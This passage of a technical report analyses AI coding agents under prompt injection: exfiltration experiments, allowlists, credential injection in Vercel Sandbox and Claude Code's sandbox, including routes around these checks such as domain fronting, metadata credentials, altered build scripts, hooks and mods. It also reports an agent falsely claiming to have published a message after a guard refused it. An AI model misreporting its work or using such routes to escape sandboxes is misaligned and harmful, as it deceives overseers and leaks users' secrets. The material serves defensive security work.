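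These counts include any request to the attacker's server, even one without the secret. Lan and colleagues measure leaked content with Leak@*k*, the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first *k* requests. For split transmissions they report a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158. Under their definition, Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because a run with sensitive data in its first request also has it in its first three. They do not explain the discrepancy, so their claim that splitting the secret cuts Leak@1 by 73% needs checking too. They also define a completion rate for split transmissions but give no figure for it, so it is unclear how often an attacker would have received the whole secret. The defence comparison avoids these problems because it used only single requests and counted whether they arrived.

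### What each defence changed

All the defences faced the same attack, with the instructions in the page body and a single request, for 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the attacker | Share of runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.000 |
| Stricter system prompt | 20 | 0.667 |
| Delimiters around web content | 30 | 1.000 |
| Stricter prompt and delimiters | 17 | 0.567 |
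| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0.000 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0.000 |
| Filter for sensitive keywords | 7 | 0.000 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0.000 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0.000 |

The stricter system prompt told the model to obey only the user and to treat web content as data. It reduced leaks from 30 runs to 20, a drop too large to plausibly be chance, but two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. Delimiters marking the web content as untrusted made no difference alone. Combining them with the stricter prompt resulted in three fewer leaks than the prompt alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

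With the allowlist, the model still tried to contact the attacker in every run, but the check blocked every attempt. The model was deceived as thoroughly as with no defence. In the notation for leaks, U and R stayed true while N became false. This directly supports the main argument for lockdown, that it works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

The results for the other filters are less convincing. The address filter looked for suspicious words, one of which appeared in the test's own collection address, and the keyword filter looked for terms that matched the label of the test's secret. Attempts also fell to seven with the keyword filter and to none with the filter for random-looking values, although a filter that inspects a finished request shouldn't change how often the model tries to send one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such values when monitoring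 is active, but they don't explain how it would know about the monitoring. A difference in how the test recorded attempts seems at least as likely.

### What zero leaks in 30 runs can support

If the true leak rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no leaks in 30 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^30. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.095, so the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is roughly 10%. Sampling error matters little for an allowlist, because checking the same hostname against the same list gives the same answer every time. The larger uncertainty is how the allowlist would handle requests that the experiment didn't include.

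Lan and colleagues chose an attacker domain that no reasonable allowlist would contain, and they acknowledge that a real attacker might use a compromised legitimate site or a trusted site that redirects visitors elsewhere. They did not test leaks through DNS. They class the allowlist as a network-layer defence, but they ran the check when the agent called its tool. Their agent executed no code, so the experiment can't show whether a malicious package could avoid the check by opening its own connection, as it could with Union's allowlist.

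The choice of model matters more for the prompt defences than for the allowlist. A newer model trained against injections might resist far more often, as OpenAI's 98% figure for the first Codex model suggests. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could also be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they tested only one model. They describe their success rates as a lower bound because the attacks were simple, but they also say that the set-up favoured the attacker, with the secret in plain view and a minimal system prompt. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate for deployed agents and could be too high or too low.

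The allowlist also stayed the same throughout each run. The task would suit per-phase permissions, because the agent needs the network to fetch the page but not to summarise it. If the program fetched the page and removed the request tool before the model read it, even an attacker's server on the allowlist would receive nothing through that tool. Lan and colleagues did not try this or report whether the summaries remained useful under each defence.

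### Tools that run outside the code sandbox

In this experiment, the dangerous request came from one of the agent's own tools. Many products run such tools in the agent's main process or on the provider's servers, so closing the code sandbox's network does not affect them.

Claude Code works this way on a developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. WebFetch, the tool for reading web pages, follows separate permission rules, and Anthropic warns that the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit it. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access. In the repair example, the developer could block every domain for shell commands to stop the tests from sending the database password. But if a test printed the password and an injected instruction misled the model, WebFetch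 could still send the password out in a web address, unless its permission rules forbade the destination.

To put the file tools, web tools and local servers behind the same boundary as the shell, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. That boundary can't be completely closed, because the process still has to reach the model.

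OpenAI also separates the two kinds of access in the version of Codex that runs on a developer's machine. Shell commands have no network access by default, and a separate setting controls web search. By default, search reads from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. An attacker who owns a page therefore sees no request when Codex reads it, though the stored copy may still contain an injection. If a developer turns on network access for commands, limiting where they can connect also requires turning on OpenAI's network proxy feature, which applies destination rules to the scripts and programs the commands start. For agents built on its API, OpenAI advises developers to configure network access according to where each tool connection runs.

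ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode that restricts the tools themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) states that browsing in this mode uses only cached content, so no live request leaves OpenAI's controlled network. The mode also turns off features such as deep research and file downloads. It applies to a whole chat and does not change between phases. Willison (2026) welcomed it as a response to his three conditions for data theft.

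OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists several gaps in the mode's protection. Injections can still reach the model in cached pages or uploaded files and make its answers wrong. In company workspaces, the mode does not automatically disable every connected app, and OpenAI advises administrators not to let apps write anything an attacker might see. The mode also leaves Codex's network access unchanged, so a company that turns it on for ChatGPT must configure Codex separately.

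Outside Lockdown Mode, OpenAI checks complete web addresses as well as restricting tools. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the address itself can carry data, as with Codex's read requests. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI's crawler records the public addresses it finds, and ChatGPT may open those freely but treats an address it has composed itself as unsafe. If such an address would pass on information from the conversation, OpenAI either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. An address that was public before the conversation began can't contain a secret from it. This check is much narrower than a domain allowlist, which accepts any address on a permitted host.

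An agent's reply can also cause a network request. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor warns that if an attacker manipulates an agent into including private data in a link, the preview can leak the data without anyone clicking. The messaging service fetches the preview, so the request bypasses any firewall around the agent's sandbox. The simplest remedy, which Willison (2024) noted, is for an app that posts to Slack to turn off previews for its own messages.

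### Comparing the same agent with the network open and closed

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, ran the experiment closest to a direct test of network access. They gave a coding agent small repository tasks, some with malicious instructions in files or tool results that the agent would read. The agent ran on one local open-weight model and attempted each task twice in each configuration.

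One configuration left the network open, and another closed it and made protected files read-only. In a third, the sandbox stayed closed, but a separate guard checked requests before a helper program on the host sent them to approved destinations. Singh and Srinivasa counted a run as harmful if a secret reached one of their servers, the agent contacted an unapproved server, or a protected file changed.

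| Configuration | First set: harmful attacked runs | First set: ordinary runs completed | Larger set: harmful attacked runs | Larger set: ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network open | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Network closed, protected files read-only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| As above, with guard and host helper | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

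In the larger set, all 12 ordinary runs that required the network failed when it was closed, while all 12 local ones succeeded. This is encouraging for per-phase permissions, because a test suite that needs no outside host should still work with the network closed. However, a run that ends with an upload can't stay offline throughout.

The read-only files complicate the comparison because they can prevent harm without any network restriction. Counting only leaked secrets removes most of this problem. Secrets leaked in 5 of 14 attacked runs in the first set and 6 of 36 in the larger one when the network was open, and in none when it was closed. Singh and Srinivasa give 95% upper bounds on the leak rate with the network closed of about 19% for the first set (0 of 14) and 8% for the larger one (0 of 36). They caution that these bounds apply only to the tasks they wrote, which they had already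 explored before the main runs.

They also ran a smaller test with OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox. A restrictive policy reduced harmful runs from 10 of 12 to none, but it also reduced completed ordinary runs from 4 of 4 to 2 of 4. The policy also limited which files the agent could write, so this test has the same complication.

The host helper restored every ordinary upload in both main sets, but it also delivered secrets because the guard approved the destination without checking what the request contained. Adding a check for complete lines copied from sensitive files stopped the leaks in the first set. Two attacks still succeeded in the larger set because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line.

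For one upload task, Singh and Srinivasa then allowed only a fixed public message. This blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate uploads, because they represented a line break differently. A version that tolerated such differences delivered the legitimate uploads and still blocked the attacks. After each of the four refusals under the first version, the agent claimed to have published the message. An orchestrator should therefore check that a delivery arrived rather than rely on the agent's report.

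Allowlists did much worse in *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026), which tested malicious Skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. In the main tests, every attempted attack got through when nothing checked outgoing requests, and 75.0% got through a fixed allowlist. Gao and colleagues had directed some attacks at destinations already on the list, including the task's own recipient. Lan and colleagues put their attacker outside the list and measured no leaks. Both results depend on where the experimenters placed the attacker, so neither is a general success rate for allowlists.

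Gao and colleagues also tested rules specific to each task, which check the recipient, the content and the amount sent. A language model proposes these rules before the run, but ordinary code enforces them and rejects any proposal that would widen the host's existing permissions. No attempted attack got through. Agents delivered the required output in 68.4% of ordinary runs with these rules and 66.7% without any check, so the rules did not appear to make agents less reliable. However, the content check worked on ordinary uploads because the tasks sent them unencrypted. If a program encrypted its traffic, the check could not read the content and the system would hold the request back.

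*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) compared ways of setting permissions within a repair task. When one list of permitted operations covered the whole task, the attack still succeeded in 33 of 75 runs. The sub-agent that ran the tests read the malicious output and could also change source code, a permission only the patching sub-agent needed. Giving each sub-agent its own permissions blocked that route. Agents with separate permissions completed 68 of 75 repairs, against 72 with no restrictions, and two of their seven failures came from permissions that were too narrow. This supports setting permissions separately for each part of a task, but the permissions covered operations such as writing files, not network destinations.

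No published experiment from 2026 appears to compare the same agent under open, fixed and per-phase network access with everything else unchanged. Singh and Srinivasa closed the network for whole runs, so they did not measure delayed leaks or how often an agent needs the network again after lockdown. The repair example would make a suitable test if the attacker controlled a destination on the allowlist in some runs and one outside it in others. The experimenters would need to record which phase each leak came from and whether the finished repair reached the code host.

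## Vercel Sandbox: keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Lan and colleagues, like Singh and Srinivasa, left the secret where the agent could read it and tested ways to stop the secret from leaving. If the secret is a credential, an operator can instead keep it out of the sandbox. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, offers this in Vercel Sandbox, which runs customers' code in small virtual machines.

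The registry token in the repair example is a bearer credential, so a copy works from any computer until the token expires or someone revokes it. Vercel points out that every program in a sandbox can read a key stored in an environment variable or a file. A hostile package can therefore copy the token during the tests, while the network is closed, and leak it at delivery, or a week later when someone restores a snapshot with network access. A token is also only a few dozen characters long, so it is much easier to hide than a stolen source file.

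### Vercel's three policy modes

Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes three modes. In allow-all, the default, a sandbox can reach the whole public internet. In deny-all, it can't reach anything or make DNS lookups. A user-defined policy blocks everything except the domains and address ranges the operator lists. An empty user-defined policy works like deny-all, which is also true in Harbor but not in Tensorlake or E2B.

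An operator can change the policy while the sandbox runs, as with Tensorlake. In Vercel's example, the sandbox starts in allow-all to install packages and download data. While the agent works, the sandbox can reach only Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests to language models. It can then reach one storage bucket to upload the result, and after that all network access is blocked. The agent program runs inside the sandbox and needs the gateway, so the untrusted code in this example never runs fully offline. The gateway also requires a key.

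Rules for address ranges are riskier than rules for domains. Code can connect directly to any address in a permitted range, and this traffic bypasses credential injection. A policy that permits only address ranges also leaves DNS lookups unrestricted, so code can use them to send data out of the sandbox.

### How the firewall adds a credential

A program normally accepts an encrypted connection only if the server's certificate comes from a certificate authority that the program trusts. Vercel adds an authority of its own to the sandbox's trusted list, which lets its firewall decrypt selected requests. Installing a package from a private registry would work as follows:

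1. Vercel creates a certificate authority for this one sandbox and installs its certificate there.
2. The installer sends an ordinary encrypted request without the real token.
3. The firewall, which runs on the host machine, intercepts the connection and reads the requested hostname from the handshake, as Tensorlake's proxy does. It refuses hosts that the policy does not allow. If a host is allowed but has no special rule, the firewall passes its traffic on without decrypting it.
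4. The registry has an injection rule, so the firewall answers in its place with a certificate from the sandbox's authority and decrypts the request.
5. The firewall adds the header that carries the token and overwrites any header of the same name that the installer set.
6. It opens a new encrypted connection to the real registry and forwards the request.

Vercel discards the authority when the sandbox stops. The token stays on the host throughout, so even code with full control of the virtual machine can't read it there. In the notation for leaks, R is false for the token in every phase. Codex cloud, by contrast, removes a secret only after setup, so package scripts have a chance to read it first.

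Credential injection stops a compromised agent from exfiltrating the injected credential, but not the repository or the password file. Vercel claimed more when it announced the feature, saying that such an agent has nothing to exfiltrate. One example in the announcement injects two tokens and leaves every other domain open, so code in that sandbox couldn't steal the tokens but could send the whole repository anywhere.

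Other companies recommend or sell the same design. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a version in which functions outside the sandbox attach the credentials. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a proxy that injects credentials to developers who host agents themselves, and NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance also includes injection. Vercel at first limited the feature to paying customers, but the free plan now includes it (Tuttle, *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan*, 2026).

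### A policy for the registry token

Besides the host, Vercel's rules can specify the path, method, query and headers of a request, which limits what a package script can do with the token at the registry. For the install phase of the repair example, the operator could write:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "packages.example.com": [
      {
        "match": {
          "path": { "startsWith": "/repair-team/" },
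          "method": ["GET"]
        },
        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer REGISTRY_TOKEN" } }
        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The orchestrator replaces REGISTRY_TOKEN with the real token before it sends the policy to Vercel. The firewall then checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. It adds the token to downloads from the team's part of the registry and answers every other request with a 403 error, without contacting the registry. Installers download packages with GET, but publishing uses POST or PUT, so a worm like Shai-Hulud could not publish infected packages through this policy, even if the token had publishing rights.

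Without the last rule, the policy would look almost as strict but would not block any requests to the registry. Vercel warns that matchers (the conditions in a rule) only select which requests the rule handles. A request that matches no rule goes to the permitted host unchanged. It would not carry the team's token, but it could carry stolen data or someone else's token.

Vercel's August 2026 article describes a sample policy as injecting a credential "only for one operation". But the sample has no conditions on path or method, so the firewall would add the credential to every request to that host.

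The same approach works less well for delivery. Git needs both GET and POST to push a branch, so restricting HTTP methods achieves little. A path rule can limit the credential to the project's repository, provided the path ends in a slash, because the prefix /team/project also matches /team/project-old. It can't limit the push to one branch, because Git sends the branch name in the body of the request. The operator can set that limit at the code host, or have Vercel's firewall forward the request to their own proxy, which can inspect the body and reject the push.

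### Theft and misuse

Stealing a credential means copying it and using it elsewhere. Misuse means that hostile code sends requests through the permitted route and lets the firewall add the credential. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) states that credential injection prevents theft but not misuse while the system is running. Hostile code can use the credential without reading it, so misuse in phase *p* requires only U(*p*) and an open route on which the firewall adds the credential.

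Misuse is still easier to contain than theft. The operator can stop misuse by closing the route, although this won't restore a deleted branch, and can log every request at the firewall. A stolen token keeps working after the sandbox is gone, and the thief's requests never pass through the firewall.

Even under the strict registry policy, a malicious package could download the team's other private packages, save their source code and wait for the delivery phase. The path rule should therefore cover only the packages this project needs.

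Delivery is riskier because the credential allows writes to the repository. As with Tensorlake, the rules apply to the whole sandbox, so if a package left a process running after the tests, the firewall would add the credential to that process's pushes too. The process could then add its own commit after someone had reviewed the agent's patch. Pushing the reviewed patch from a fresh sandbox avoids this.

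An operator can address misuse by reducing what the credential can do or by closing the network route. The operator can narrow the credential's rights both in the firewall rule and at the service that issues it. Doing both is safer because a mistake in one then does less damage.

Ubl and Arora also recommend running the agent's control program and the code it generates in separate environments, as Claude Cowork does. In Vercel's AI Gateway example, the two share a sandbox, so any program the agent starts could send requests to a model at the operator's expense.

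### A trusted domain is not a trusted recipient

Credential injection protects only credentials. Code in the sandbox can still send other data to an outsider's account on a permitted service, because a domain allowlist doesn't distinguish between accounts. SecurityWeek reported a case from 2025 in which prompt injection could make Claude send a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account, since the sandbox could reach Anthropic's service.

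Overwriting headers partly protects against data theft. If hostile code uploads data with an outsider's key, the firewall replaces that key with the operator's, so the data should end up in the operator's account. This works only if the rule covers the request and the service takes its key from that header alone. A request that matches no rule keeps the outsider's key, which is another reason to reject everything the earlier rules don't cover. Hostile code may also be able to leak data by using the operator's credential to post it publicly, such as in a comment on an open-source project.

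Some services give each customer a separate hostname, as with the storage bucket in Vercel's example. The hostname then identifies the recipient, unless a program uses domain fronting to reach another customer on the same infrastructure. Vercel's firewall can prevent this by setting the request's Host header to the permitted name, but only if it decrypts the connection.

### What survives lockdown

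An operator who must give an agent access to an authenticated service has four main choices. They differ in what hostile code can still read after the network closes and what it can do when a route reopens.

| Choice | Readable after lockdown | Value of a copy that gets out later | What an open route to the service permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in a variable or file | The key | Full, until someone revokes the key | Everything the key allows |
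| Secret removed after setup | Nothing, unless setup left a copy | Full, if a copy exists | Nothing without a copy |
| Short-lived, narrow token | The token | None after it expires | A few operations, until it expires |
| Injection | Nothing | No copy exists | Whatever the rule and the credential allow |

Removing a secret after setup works only if nothing hostile runs during setup. A short-lived token requires less trust in setup, but it must expire before the network reopens. Suppose the orchestrator issues a 15-minute registry token at 10:00, closes the network at 10:04 and reopens it for delivery at 10:40. A package that saved the token during the tests would have only an expired copy to send. If delivery began at 10:12 because the repair went quickly, the copy would still work for three minutes. Revoking the token when the network closes, if the service allows it, is safer than relying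 on expiry. Neither expiry nor revocation helps if code steals the token during installation and sends it out immediately.

Vercel's *How v0 authenticates to Snowflake without exposing the user's OAuth token* describes combining injection with short-lived tokens. v0 is Vercel's tool for generating applications, and Snowflake is a service for storing and querying company data. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's reusable token and adds it when a generated application logs in. For some login methods, Snowflake then issues a session token, which enters the sandbox.

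v0's helper code normally ends the session after each query by closing the connection. If hostile code bypassed the helper and left a session open, Snowflake would by default end it only after four hours of inactivity. Vercel says that deleting the sandbox removes the session token, but this would not remove a copy already sent outside the sandbox.

Injection leaves the least behind in the sandbox, so it is the best of the four where a service accepts its credential in a header. It can't protect the database password in the repair example, because Vercel's firewall doesn't apply injection rules to connections to Postgres, a common database, though it can restrict them by hostname. A throwaway database remains the better solution there, since the tests would still need a password they can read.

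### Credentials from the cloud metadata service

Code in a sandbox may still be able to request keys even if none are stored in the sandbox's files or variables. Cloud providers can give a virtual machine an identity with its own permissions. Programs on the machine get temporary credentials for that identity from a metadata service at an internal address. The service generally can't distinguish the operator's software from a malicious package on the same machine.

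These requests do not cross the internet, so a rule that blocks only internet traffic may leave the metadata service reachable during a supposedly offline phase. Hostile code could then save the credentials to send out later. The credentials expire, but the code can request new ones for as long as it can reach the service.

Upstash, another sandbox provider, blocks its containers from reaching metadata services and private networks. Operators who run sandboxes on their own cloud machines have to add this block themselves. In Vercel's firewall, denied address ranges override allowed ones, so an operator who opens a private network can still block a sensitive address within it. Anthropic advises giving the agent's cloud account minimal permissions, which limits the damage if the block fails.

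### What decryption costs

Some programs keep their own list of certificate authorities and reject the firewall's certificate. Vercel's *Runtimes* lists eleven environment variables that Vercel sets so that common tools, including pip, npm and Git, accept the certificate. Other programs need manual configuration. A container started inside the sandbox also has its own list, so its requests to configured destinations fail until someone installs the certificate in the container.

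Certificate pinning is harder to accommodate. A program that uses it accepts only a particular certificate or key for a server, regardless of which certificate authorities the machine trusts. The operator then has to let the program's traffic through undecrypted, so the firewall cannot add a credential or check the request path.

Decryption also exposes request contents to the host, which is one reason Tensorlake avoids it. Vercel reduces this exposure by decrypting only connections to domains whose rules require it.

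The injecting proxy needs protection because it holds credentials and processes requests written by hostile code. Vercel found a flaw in the first version of its Snowflake proxy, which replaced a placeholder with the real token wherever the placeholder appeared in a request. Generated code controls part of each request, so it could have put the placeholder in ordinary data and received the real token in a reply. Vercel now inserts the token only in the fields that Snowflake uses for authentication and rejects any request with the placeholder elsewhere.

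In its first 15 days, the proxy added credentials to about 13,000 requests and made no such rejections. This suggests that the check does not interfere with normal use, but it is little evidence that the check resists attack, since nobody appears to have triggered it.

Anthropic describes an alternative that needs no decryption. The agent calls a tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. For the repair task, the tool could accept a reviewed patch and push it to one fixed branch. If only the agent's control program can call the tool, a malicious package has no direct route to the code host, although an injected instruction might still cause the model to use the tool. Each service needs its own tool, whereas a proxy that injects credentials works with existing programs.

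Vercel sells the product it describes, and there is still little evidence for its security claims. Vercel (2026) invited outside researchers to attack the sandbox from 18 August to 1 September, with rewards of up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total. The challenge covered attempts to retrieve injected credentials, and Vercel promised to publish the techniques and fixes afterwards. No results appear to be public yet. Vercel did not mention misuse of a credential through a permitted route in the announcement, so the results may be more informative about theft than about misuse.

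## Claude Code: files that remain after the network is closed

Vercel's firewall can keep a token out of the sandbox, but the repository has to be inside, and code running in the sandbox can change the repository. The problem is greater with Claude Code on a developer's machine, because the agent works in the developer's own project directory. After the tests finish, the developer opens, builds and publishes the same files with full network access.

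### How the sandbox confines a command

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox for shell commands, partly because users who constantly click "approve" may stop reading what they approve. With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run a command without asking because the operating system limits what the command can do.

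In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved nearly all the prompts they saw. Neither finding measures security. Even a careful user would approve most prompts, since most commands in ordinary work are presumably harmless, and Anthropic does not report how many of the removed prompts would have stopped an attack.

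On Linux, the bubblewrap tool starts each command with a restricted view of the file system and its own network namespace, a private network with no connection to the real one. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework enforces the file rules and by default blocks connections other than the one to Claude Code's proxy. Both mechanisms also cover any process that the command starts. This matters because an application can check a command before it starts but can't see or control what the command's subprocesses do, according to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (NVIDIA AI red team, January 2026).

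The proxy runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox, and checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains. As with Union's allowlist, environment variables direct programs to the proxy, but here a hostile program that ignores them has no direct route out, so its connection fails. UDP traffic can't leave the sandbox. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so Anthropic warns that programs may still use domain fronting to reach hosts outside the list. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that a setting meant to block all outbound traffic allowed all of it until a fix in November 2025.

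A developer has to change several defaults before relying on this boundary. The sandbox is off by default. If it can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after an approval. Each of these fallbacks has its own setting to turn it off. On Linux, only an optional filter blocks Unix sockets, which a command could use to make a background service act for it.

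### Approvals that last longer than a phase

The list of allowed domains starts empty. In the repair example, the installer's first request to the registry prompts the developer, and if they answer "Yes", the registry stays reachable for the rest of the session. The tests then run with access the developer granted for installation. After a few approvals, the session has the fixed policy that per-phase permissions are meant to replace. For this reason, NVIDIA recommends never saving an approval, although asking every time brings back the interruptions the sandbox was meant to remove.

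Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier, not the user, reviews actions, can grant network access for a single command. Claude lists the hosts the command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. If it approves, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. The installer can therefore reach the registry without giving the test runner any access, unless someone has already added the registry to the session's list.

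The weakness is that one model requests the access and another approves it. An administrator or developer can instead set a strict allowlist, which no approval during the session can widen. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then refuses the per-command lists, so a developer has to choose between this protection and a list that changes with each command.

### What the defaults leave readable

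| Resource | What a sandboxed command gets by default | How a developer can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Nearly the whole computer | Block reads outside the working directories, or deny named paths |
| Writing files | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer has added | Deny named paths |
| Environment variables | Everything the parent process has | Remove or mask named variables |
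| Network | No host until someone approves it | Set a strict allowlist |

By default, file isolation limits only writing to specific directories, although the 2025 announcement first describes it as limiting Claude to those directories. Anthropic's documentation from June 2026 lists SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials among the files that a command can still read. In the repair example, a malicious package could therefore read the password file and the registry token during the tests, as well as keys to systems unrelated to the repair.

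After its phishing exercise, Anthropic named two defences that would have worked: blocking the outgoing request and preventing access to the credentials file. By default, the sandbox blocks the request but leaves the file readable. Wide read access probably avoids many compatibility problems, because compilers and package managers read files all over a machine.

Blocking a path in the sandbox's read rules doesn't stop Claude's own Read tool from opening it, just as the sandbox's domain list doesn't limit WebFetch. In guidance updated in August 2026, the University of Vermont recommends that administrators set a permission rule for paths Claude should never touch, since users can't override it. Users can widen the sandbox's read rules unless the administrator locks those as well.

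### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues for combining the two limits because a compromised agent with no network limit could send out the SSH keys, and one with no file limit could alter something on the machine to gain network access. The second risk matters for lockdown because the closed network applies only to processes inside the sandbox. If a sandboxed command can change a file that a process outside will later run, the attacker's changes will run without that network restriction.

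*Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reported in July that developers can now turn off Claude Code's file isolation and keep its network rules. Anthropic warns that a command could then write startup files or Claude Code's own settings and use them to widen its access on the next run. It recommends turning off file isolation only for workloads the developer trusts not to do this, which rules out unreviewed packages. A repository's own settings can't turn file isolation off, so cloning a hostile project does not disable it.

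The notation for leaks needs one more condition to cover this case. For a phase *p* and a later phase *q*, let W(*p*, *q*) mean that code in *p* can change something that runs in *q*. Then

U(*p*) and W(*p*, *q*) imply U(*q*),

even if the operator expected to run only trusted code in *q*. If *q* takes place on the developer's ordinary machine, R(*q*) and N(*q*) usually hold as well, and all three conditions for a direct leak are met. R(*p*) does not appear, because the code does not need to read a secret while it is offline. It can wait until it runs somewhere with more secrets. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox, as Vercel does, therefore gives no protection against altered files.

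### What offline tests can leave behind

If a malicious package runs during the tests in the repair example, it can still leave several kinds of files for later, even when the network is fully closed.

| What the code leaves | What happens later | Can a sandboxed command write it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| A secret in the patch | Delivery publishes it on the code host | Yes |
| A secret in a log or test report | A build service stores the file or attaches it to the pull request | Yes |
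| A secret in a cached image | Later tasks start from the image | Only if the image is built from writable directories |
| An altered build script | The next build runs it | Yes |
| Altered editor settings | The editor may act on them when the developer opens the project | No, for common editors in the working directory |
| An altered repository hook | Git runs it during a later operation, such as a commit | No, in the working directory |

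The first three are delayed leaks. A log can be worse than a patch because more people may be able to read it and reviewers seldom check it. A cached image exposes the secret to anyone who starts a task from it, as in Codex's shared container caches.

The last three damage integrity, meaning that people can no longer trust the files to do what they did before. An altered build script may do more harm than the original theft would have, because the server that builds the project often holds its deployment keys. The attacker could use those keys to gain access to production, even though lockdown had protected the developer's password.

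A file rule can protect a network rule, as it does with repository hooks. On macOS, pushing a branch over SSH does not work inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests switching to HTTPS or, failing that, running Git's network commands outside the sandbox, where they can reach any host. A hook that Git ran during such a push would have the same access. The developer's only protection is that commands inside the sandbox can't write hooks in the working directory.

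A file can also take effect before the user has agreed to trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported flaws in how Claude Code opened projects. In the simplest case, a repository's settings file defined a hook (a command that Claude Code runs automatically), and Claude Code ran it at startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading a project's configuration. The user still has to judge whether the project is safe, and a colleague who has trusted the folder for months has little reason to say no.

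### Exposing fewer files

The simplest countermeasure is to give the task only the files it needs. In Claude Code, one setting hides the home directory and other user files from sandboxed commands, apart from the working directories and a few exceptions. According to Anthropic's release notes, another setting has made Claude's file-editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories since 30 October 2026.

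Claude Cowork isolates files further by running code in a virtual machine that contains only the folder the user selected and a configuration folder. The user can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable with deletion blocked. Anthropic found that the software must resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it checks whether a path is inside the permitted folder. Otherwise, a link inside the folder could lead outside it.

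NVIDIA recommends a form of per-phase permission for files. If a sandbox must read anything outside the workspace, it should ideally do so only during startup. The sandbox could load the developer's shell configuration files, then make R false for them before untrusted code runs. This doesn't protect the files' contents if startup copies them into environment variables that the tests can read.

None of this protects secrets that belong to the project. The password file in the repair example is inside the workspace, so a rule that blocks everything outside the workspace doesn't cover it. The developer can block access to that file separately if the tests don't need it. But the repository's history may still contain an older copy, so replacing the password is safer than hiding the file. Making a folder read-only prevents changes to its files, but they can still be copied.

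### Keeping configuration and hooks read-only

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory. They are limiting outbound connections, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. The team wants the last rule to be absolute, so the user can edit such files by hand but can't approve an edit by the agent. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* adopts the same three controls, which shows that the advice is spreading but isn't independent evidence for it. NVIDIA bases the advice on experience rather than published attack rates.

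Claude Code follows much of this advice. A sandboxed command can't change Claude Code's settings, common editors' settings or Git's hooks, even in the writable project directory, and no allow rule lifts this protection. But if this makes a Git command fail, Claude may offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, so one approval can bypass the protection. NVIDIA's list also includes CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude reads when it starts, but Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't include the project's copy. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in such a file returns every time the agent starts.

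Coverage also depends on the platform when a developer runs the entire Claude Code process in Anthropic's separate sandbox program. On macOS, this program checks each write as it happens, so it also protects repositories created during the session. On Linux, it builds its list of protected files at launch and misses any that appear later. Anthropic therefore advises developers to review new files after an unattended run.

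Mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, are another way to change configuration besides shell commands. Any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox. Since 9 November 2026, mods that Claude writes turn on without user approval in auto mode and in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. According to Anthropic, this happens even if an administrator has locked the network domains or turned off retries outside the sandbox. An injected instruction that gets Claude to write a mod could therefore be more dangerous than a malicious package. Running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine confines mods too.

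Read-only rules can't cover files the agent has to edit. A repair may legitimately change a test, a build script or the list of dependencies, all of which run later or determine what runs. The only remaining safeguard for those files is to check their contents.

### Discarding the workspace

Discarding the sandbox after each task removes any altered files that nobody exported. Claude Code's local sandbox restricts commands but leaves the project directory in place, so this cleanup requires a separate clone in a container or virtual machine that the developer can delete.

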